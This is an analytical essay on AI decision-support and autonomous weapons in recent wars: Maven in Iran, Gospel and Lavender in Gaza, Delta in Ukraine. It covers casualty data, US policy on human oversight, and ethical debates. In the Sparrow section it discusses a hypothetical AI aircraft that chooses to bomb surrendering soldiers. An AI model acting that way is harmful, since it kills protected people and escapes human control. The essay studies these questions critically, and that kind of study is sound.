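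Lack of time is the usual obstacle to reviewing targets carefully. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* records a similar concern that approval could become "a mere formality". Neither source gives a measured review time, and the US military hasn't published one.

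After approval, the system sends the order to a firing unit. While the missile is in the air, the targeted lorry may drive away or a bus may stop beside it. Someone watching live video can stop the attack only if the weapon allows it and there is still time.

The same screen then shows video of the result, and Maven stores the damage assessment. Analysts can see from above that the launcher is burning, but they usually can't see who was inside the warehouse. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, a false identification can stay in the records as a success. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Military Times cites.

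### Speed and scale

The most quoted measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco, who interviewed people involved and watched a development exercise, writes that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, this is a large reduction. But the corps was attacking practice targets, and Probasco doesn't publish the measure of performance. The comparison is about efficiency and doesn't establish that the smaller team would make as few mistakes about real people.

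Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, whether to strike a target or reject it. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Sandboxx writes that Maven can nominate 1,000 targets an hour, but nominating targets is different from deciding on them, because software can list targets much faster than a staff can examine them.

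The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautions that AI was not solely responsible. Planners can also prepare strikes on fixed sites long before a war begins, so the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

O'Connor writes that the number had reached 13,000 after one month, which is probably too early. The Trump administration claimed 11,000 on the war's 32nd day, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites Central Command for more than 13,000 as of 9 April, almost six weeks in. Even using the later date, the average was more than 300 a day.

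Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the Iran war. Working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar's figures, which are best read as a sales pitch, imply that each planner became more than a thousand times as productive.

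By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Central Command had told Washington that its list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. The war continued. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards winning.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel built its targeting software partly because its air force kept running out of targets in Gaza. An analyst reviews the targets proposed by one such program, Gospel, and decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting directorate had gone from producing 50 Gaza targets a year to 100 a day in the war of May 2021. Other accounts attribute to Gospel about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war, so Kohavi's figure seems to describe the output of the whole directorate, including its hundreds of soldiers.

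The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, found that Gospel had learned from examples of what analysts accepted as targets but not from what they examined and rejected, because the military had discarded that material. Software that learns mainly from accepted targets has little chance to learn to recognize buildings that are not targets. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed the problem.

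Lavender applies a similar method to people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that it had at one point listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the army approved it for wide use after a sample check found it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it. The officers also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked suspects until they were at home, so a strike on a wrongly listed man could also kill his family and neighbours.

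One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes these officers' accounts, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

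The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own practice and can't be assumed to hold for every reviewer. The military's reply describes the rules but not what officers did under pressure to find more targets. Reviewing three dozen names at 20 seconds each would take only 12 minutes. If the estimate is accurate, the number of names alone doesn't explain why the reviews were so short, and the officer may have seen little reason to look longer.

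More capacity can also change who becomes a target. An official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told the Guardian that Israel had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but now appeared to target suspected members whatever their rank. Commanders made that choice, which was practical because software could produce thousands of names.

### Delta and drone guidance in Ukraine

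Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops. It does much of what the early steps of Maven do for American headquarters, but many of its users are close to the front and may be directing a drone or gun only a few kilometres away.

Some of Ukraine's information has come from the United States. According to Manson, American analysts looked for Russian equipment and passed on "points of interest", a term they preferred to "targets" because Washington didn't want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case, 18 minutes after receiving the information, the Ukrainians hit what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher.

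With semi-autonomous drones, the software's largest role comes at the end, when it steers the drone to the vehicle the operator has picked. If jamming has cut the radio link by then, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up. The operator still makes the decision to attack, but makes it earlier than with a drone that stays under human control until impact.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against equipment in the open. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk wants to reduce the operator's work over time.

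### Early Maven use in Somalia

Did Maven change the number of civilians killed? Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, tried to answer this for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. In November 2026 Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the group's records for the two years on either side of that date. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain was at least familiar to the software. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

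| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, but Airwars recorded 79. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, though this could be chance. A standard statistical test on these approximate counts gives a roughly one in four chance of a gap this large even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

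The study can't show that Maven caused any of the change. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a separate investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data, which linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. Looser rules alone could explain the Somali figures. Maven might also have helped commanders make use of those rules by finding more targets, which would make the two causes hard to separate.

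The casualty data also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that much of the record before 2019 comes from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so a change in recording could affect the comparison. The US military's totals are far lower. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. But the command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

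A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The military may not be able to do it either. After a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

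### Whether better data protects civilians

Supporters of these systems reasonably argue that they can help prevent wrongful strikes. Many such strikes happen because one office holds information that another lacks, and a single map can show the person choosing the weapon a clinic's location or another unit's warning. If analysts no longer spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data, they can spend more of it questioning an identification. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help militaries improve their record. Palantir calls its technology critical to protecting civilians.

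The Somalia figures concern early detection software, so they don't refute the supporters' argument, which is mostly about combining information, something Maven now does far better. But supporters haven't produced a comparison that shows fewer civilian deaths, and Airwars found no sign of a reduction in the one place it examined.

Commanders can use the time AI saves to check each target more thoroughly or to process more targets. Feldstein says militaries currently use the systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Lewis says that civilian deaths have often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that software which copies existing procedures can repeat this error faster. Developers could build tools to detect signs of civilians or flag old identifications for review, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for them.

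## The rules on human oversight

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike in the same way whether an analyst or a program found the target. Its main provisions on planning an attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes similar duties on all states.

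"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. For example, software might label a parked lorry as a missile launcher. If a drone is overhead and the lorry hasn't moved for an hour, the approving officer can easily order another look and probably has to. If the lorry appears to be about to fire a missile, there may be no time for another look. AI can make more checking feasible if it leaves staff more time for each target, but the treaty sets no minimum time for verifying a target.

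A separate rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the commander expects. Software can help estimate the harm. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which a target is about to move and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius than the one first planned. The system updates its damage estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They have no common unit for that comparison, and they must also ask whether the estimate relies on an old record of who lives nearby.

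The treaty's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" is one of the few clear signs that the law expects a human decision-maker. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl argues that lawyers imagine this person as perfectly rational and in control of the technology, when in practice the software influences how they see the situation. For example, a system that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from the training data, and an officer who already expects fighters in the area may not notice the mistake. Greipl thinks giving officers time to question the output would help but probably wouldn't be enough, because some errors come from assumptions developers made much earlier.

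The Pentagon's revised joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and NDTV carries its report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

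### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission.

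The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. That piece predates the 2023 version of the directive, which kept the same central sentence.

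A commander could therefore exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon select individual vehicles. This reading fits the directive's requirement that a weapon complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it stop or get further input from the operator if it can't.

One practical argument for the vague wording is that decisions allow different amounts of time. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a planned strike on a building can often wait for hours, so a fixed standard that suited one would suit the other badly. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. But the vague wording also makes it hard to show that an officer exercised too little judgement.

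The directive is more specific about design and testing. The services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators the system's status and which actions are theirs or the system's, and give clear steps for switching functions off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The table shows how these rules apply to different systems.

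| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that steers itself to a vehicle its operator has picked | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| An armed drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicles to destroy | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
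| Software that lists vehicles for an officer to attack | No | No |

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive appeared to be public in early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

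Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his letter to Hegseth, which asked how the Pentagon would prevent a rushed revision from causing unintended harm to American and allied troops. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

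The memorandum and the April doctrine both suggest that the policy may move towards less direct human control. Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The doctrine more explicitly describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In September Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

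### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that already shapes decisions to use force. Errors in this software can affect a strike even when an officer authorises it, because the software has already selected and ordered the information the officer sees, and the officer may have no quick way to verify it.

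They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these tools. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that relied on AI to generate the target. Operators would have to review each such target carefully at every stage. The software would keep readable logs, and lawyers would review the software as they review a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software running the targeting process should count as a weapon system.

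Ordinary targeting rules arguably already cover these tools. An officer who approves a target from Maven has the same duty to verify it as if it had come from a paper folder. The Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS took this view, saying that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

That is correct about who is to blame, but it doesn't ensure that the tool works well. The duty to verify a target doesn't give a programme office an accuracy standard for a detector in fog, or make anyone responsible for monitoring the software for decline once it is in use. The directive gives weapons developers duties on both accuracy and monitoring. Applying its full review to recommendation software would be clumsy, though, because a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithm can require a new round of senior approval, and suppliers change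 their language models often. The logs and the named accountable person would be easier to add.

At present the Pentagon relies mostly on softer guidance for such tools, including a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's October report:

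- Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.
- The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

The review covered ten of more than 300 projects, too few to reliably estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Still, the officials were describing their own projects, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a binding department instruction.

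### International commitments and US legislation

The political declaration on responsible military AI urges states to train the people who use or approve these systems, but it isn't legally binding, so each government decides how much training is enough.

Campaigners want a stronger standard for weapons, usually "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Such a ban could still allow an officer to approve a list of targets that software had drawn up.

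The US Congress has begun to deal with recommendation software. A law for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Bills for 2027 would do more. According to NOTUS, the Senate version would bar the military from using AI to decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would put the directive's undefined phrase into law. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

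The House version comes closer to what Rosen and Anderson-Samways want. It would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Congress had not settled the final text when the National Law Review wrote about it in October.

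### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic tried to limit the use of Claude through its contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

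Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Trump's June memorandum sets out the government's concern that troops could come to depend on a system that its supplier then disables or changes. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI, and gives suppliers no part in that.

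The Pentagon ended Anthropic's $200 million contract and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and late that month a federal judge blocked the label. In June, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's tools were still on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the department added more chatbots to GenAI.mil at the end of August, Claude was not among them.

By then the Pentagon's position had become government policy. The June memorandum orders agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or degrade an AI system the forces rely on. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as ending contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The wording is a little narrower, covering companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern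 of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agencies can grant waivers for up to a year.

The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make the rules. A company can change its terms in private negotiations, and the next supplier may not ask for any limits. But allowing "any lawful use" provides only the protections already in the law, and US law has few specific requirements for software that recommends targets. Anthropic's terms wouldn't have filled that gap, because they ruled out fully autonomous weapons, whereas in the Iran war Claude reportedly ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for people to approve.

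### Review time, qualifications and records

None of these public rules sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude defensive systems that have to react at once. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to open the original video. The Israeli officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced would have met the standard. A longer minimum would not suit every target, since a minute may be plenty for a tank in open desert but far too little for a family home.

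The rules are also vague about the reviewer's qualifications. Directive 3000.09 requires training for weapons operators but doesn't specify how much experience they need or whether they must pass a test. Trump's memorandum ordered a national security AI curriculum within 120 days, covering the capabilities and limits of current systems. It doesn't require personnel to complete the course before approving targets, or to retrain when a supplier replaces the model.

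The directive requires weapons to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. The public rules don't oblige a headquarters to record what recommendation software showed an officer, how confident the software was, or whether the officer opened the underlying images. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to a temporary suspension of the system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Investigators would need records of this kind for that review. The US military said it couldn't tell whether it had used AI for the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student.

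## The arguments over keeping a human in the loop

The rules leave open whether a person should have to approve every strike. Some philosophers and campaigners think a person should. Others would let a weapon attack on its own where people are too slow or less accurate, and some researchers think approval matters less than how the military designs, tests and limits the system. They disagree about autonomous weapons, which could attack without approval, and about recommendation software such as Maven, where an officer gives approval but may not check the recommendation closely.

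### Catching what the software misses

The most practical argument for requiring human approval is that it should prevent some wrongful attacks, because software makes mistakes that a person would notice, and a person who has to approve a strike can stop it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation relies heavily on this argument. Older air-defence systems follow rules that engineers wrote, so the engineers can trace an error afterwards. Newer software learns from examples and can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. For example, Maven's image recognition had learned mostly from footage of earlier American wars and was little use when the military tried to track refugees in Ukraine, so developers had to add satellite images of the country. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have put strips of tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software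 read it as a speed limit sign.

A person looking at the taped sign would still see a stop sign, but someone who saw only the software's label would have no reason to question it. Reviewers help when they make different mistakes from the software, which usually requires information the software didn't have or didn't use. They might know, for example, that a warehouse has recently become a clinic.

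Human reviewers also sometimes reject valid targets. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the valid ones, the share of wrong targets falls from 5 per cent to about 2, but the force loses about 48 valid targets. Most people would accept that trade if the wrong targets are family homes, but they might not if the valid targets are missiles about to hit a city. If reviewers catch only five of the 50, the share of wrong targets barely changes, and the force still loses the same number of valid ones.

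### Someone to answer for the death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face one here, and reasons roughly as follows:

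1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.
2. The designers can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, unless they were negligent.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for them either, if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine can't answer for them, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
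5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to bear full blame. The requirement that someone answer for a death comes from respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

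Critics mostly attack the claim about commanders. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that there is any separate machine agent to blame, and concludes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". John Danaher points out in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* that the law has long had doctrines for holding people accountable when they direct others to do wrong.

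These replies are convincing for today's weapons. Sparrow accepts that they resemble long-range artillery, where the commander who orders the shot takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* notes that "autonomy" can mean anything from operating without direct oversight to having free will. A detector that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no free will, so it doesn't create the gap in its original form.

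A gunner can look up how widely shells scatter, but nobody may know a detector's error rate in a new country. A commander who uses the detector there without testing it can reasonably be blamed for its errors. Blame is harder to assign if the commander relied on an honest test report that turned out to be wrong. The testers, the developers and the officer who chose the area might each have made a small mistake, and an inquiry could end without finding anyone seriously at fault.

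Human approval doesn't necessarily settle who is responsible for an error. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose AI-generated display uses radar data to mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, it is doubtful that the pilot is to blame. An officer who approves a target in Maven may be in the same position, because the officer can be identified but may have had no control over the error. Sparrow's argument supports human approval only if the person can check what the software produced.

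### The dignity of the person killed

Others object to killing by machine even if someone can be held responsible for it. They hold that nobody should be killed unless someone who understands what a life is worth has considered the decision, and that machines don't understand this. On this view, a machine that decides to kill wrongs its victim, even when the victim is an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully attack.

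The philosopher Peter Asaro, one of the main defenders of this view, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took a similar position in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which says that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Stop Killer Robots (2013), a campaign for a ban, highlights another passage in the report, which says that if letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in principle, no level of technical skill can justify it.

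Pope Leo XIV made a broader version of the argument on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists at the Vatican that certain decisions "must never be delegated". Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports his warning that a person on a target list may become "a mere data point". He said decisions about the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". His warning applies both to software that only draws up the list and to weapons that fire by themselves.

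One objection is that soldiers have long killed people without considering them as individuals. A gun crew fires at a map reference, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that the gunner at least knows what death is, or could accept the conclusion and condemn more of ordinary warfare. Sparrow partly accepts it, condemning anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Philosophers remain divided, and Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) lists several on each side.

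*Crimes of dispassion* adds that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as those they kill, because official permission and routine weaken moral restraint. Researchers could test the psychological part of this claim, but neither testing nor better accuracy figures can settle whether a machine wrongs the person it kills.

The dignity argument implies that having a human in the loop is not enough. The Israeli officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was in the loop, but 20 seconds is too short for the kind of consideration Asaro and Heyns have in mind.

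### Time to stop an escalation

Human approval also takes time, which can be useful in a crisis. If two countries' automated forces react to each other within seconds, a false alarm could become an exchange of fire before either government knows about it. A person who has to approve each attack might notice the mistake or ask a superior. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists escalation and failures that spread at machine speed among the reasons people give for a ban, although it puts dignity first.

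CNN reported in September 2026 that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Wattan News Agency, which summarised O'Connor's article in Arabic, the error emerged only after US forces had moved to make the ship submit to an inspection, and one source said it had almost started a war.

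People were involved throughout, and they still moved forces based on false information. But the error emerged before anyone fired, and a weapon that acted directly on the same intelligence might have fired before then. The public account has too little detail to show whether a human reviewer or luck kept anyone from firing.

The delay created by requiring human approval is most useful when waiting is safe. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may approve their launch almost as quickly as a machine would.

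### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot has none of these feelings and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. If robots came to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, Arkin argues, refusing to use them could lead to more civilian deaths.

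Machines already do better than people at some military tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 jets taking off from aircraft carriers. A computer sets the angle the jet needs to clear the deck, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must "remain out of the loop" but watch closely.

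But a catapult launch is a much easier problem for a computer than identifying a target. The physics is the same each time, engineers have many earlier launches to learn from, and nobody is trying to fool it. Analysts were much better than Maven at identifying objects, according to Pentagon figures from 2024, although Maven has improved since. Arkin's argument is also mostly about atrocities and panic, but an out-of-date record can mislead a machine that doesn't panic just as easily as a frightened soldier.

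A machine that is more accurate than a person might be more accurate still with a person checking it. To show that requiring human approval leads to more deaths, researchers would have to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together on similar targets, and count the civilians harmed. No military has published such a comparison from combat. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly objects that the moral case for autonomous weapons too often rests on an idealised picture of them.

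Arkin's argument is about what machines could become, and AI has progressed fast enough that his main premise could prove true for some targets. It is more likely to be true for a warship at sea than for a man in civilian clothes, whose status depends on what he is doing and why.

### The faster enemy

The argument from speed is that the faster side in a fight has the advantage, and human approval takes time, so an army that insists on approval will lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, set out an early version in 2007. As missiles and sensors improve, there will be too little time for a person to make some decisions. Human control also depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, others will have a strong reason to build them too. Sparrow concluded that requiring human approval would probably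 only postpone the problem.

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest military reason for autonomy. A drone that loses its link to jamming must either act by itself or give up its mission. But if it acts and picks the wrong target, nobody can call it back.

Air defence is the clearest example of operators having too little time. In one case from the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot missile operator had less than ten seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that people need at least three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that more than about seven adds little. It based its proposed five-second minimum on this range, citing a Canadian study of combat identification and a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The driving study may understate the time an operator needs to interpret a radar track, because drivers who look up at a road already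 know what cars look like.

Planned strikes are rarely this urgent. Paul Scharre, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that a person can authorise a target without steering the weapon, and that this often adds little delay.

The pressure to shorten human review can still grow as the other steps get faster. Suppose an army takes 60 minutes from spotting a missile launcher to firing at it, and five of those minutes are human review. If software cuts the other 55 minutes to five, the review becomes half of a ten-minute process. A commander who wants to save more time will look at the review first, even though it takes no longer than before.

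### Control before the attack

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, thinks both supporters and opponents of human approval pay too much attention to the last step. A person in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security", Kahn writes, and may add to the load on people already under stress. Kahn would rather rely on testing, training and doctrine, which armed forces can impose on their staff more strictly than most companies can. The military would still hold commanders responsible for accidents, as it does when a ship runs aground.

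Others who want human approval accept part of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an operator can't fix unreliable or opaque software once it is in use, and so wants suppliers to document known failures and suitable uses before they win a contract. Anna Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that control extends over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

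To see how this could work, imagine an armed drone over a desert. Its commander could set four limits before launch:

- The drone may attack only armoured vehicles, never people on foot or buildings.
- It must stay within a square ten kilometres across that civilians have left.
- It must stop attacking after 30 minutes.
- It may attack only vehicles that are moving towards friendly troops.

A person has still made a decision, but about a type of attack rather than each vehicle. That person may have had hours to study the area and consult a lawyer, far longer than an operator has when the drone finds a tank. Developers could similarly limit recommendation software by preventing it from proposing homes as targets, proposing any building without a recent image, or adding targets to the list faster than the staff can examine them.

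Such limits depend on conditions staying as the commander expected. Refugees might drive into the square after ten minutes, and the ban on attacking buses works only if the drone can recognise one. Limits on area and time could reasonably replace approval of each attack over open sea, but not in a town, where too much changes. Limits are also easy to loosen under pressure. A commander can double the width of the square, which quadruples its area and could affect many people, without having to look at any of them.

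Kahn makes a good case that human approval isn't sufficient, but this doesn't mean armies should drop it. A careless review might improve if reviewers had more time and better information. Design limits that keep the software from proposing the worst targets can also help, because reviewers then have fewer cases to examine and can spend longer on each.

### How much time reviewers have

The average time a reviewer can spend on each target is the total number of minutes all reviewers work, divided by the number of targets and by the number of people who must see each one. Twenty reviewers working for 24 hours without rest would have 28,800 minutes in total. For 1,000 targets, that is 28.8 minutes per target, or 14.4 minutes for each reviewer if two people must see every target.

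Nobody can review targets well for 24 hours without a break, so the table also shows shorter shifts and other staff sizes.

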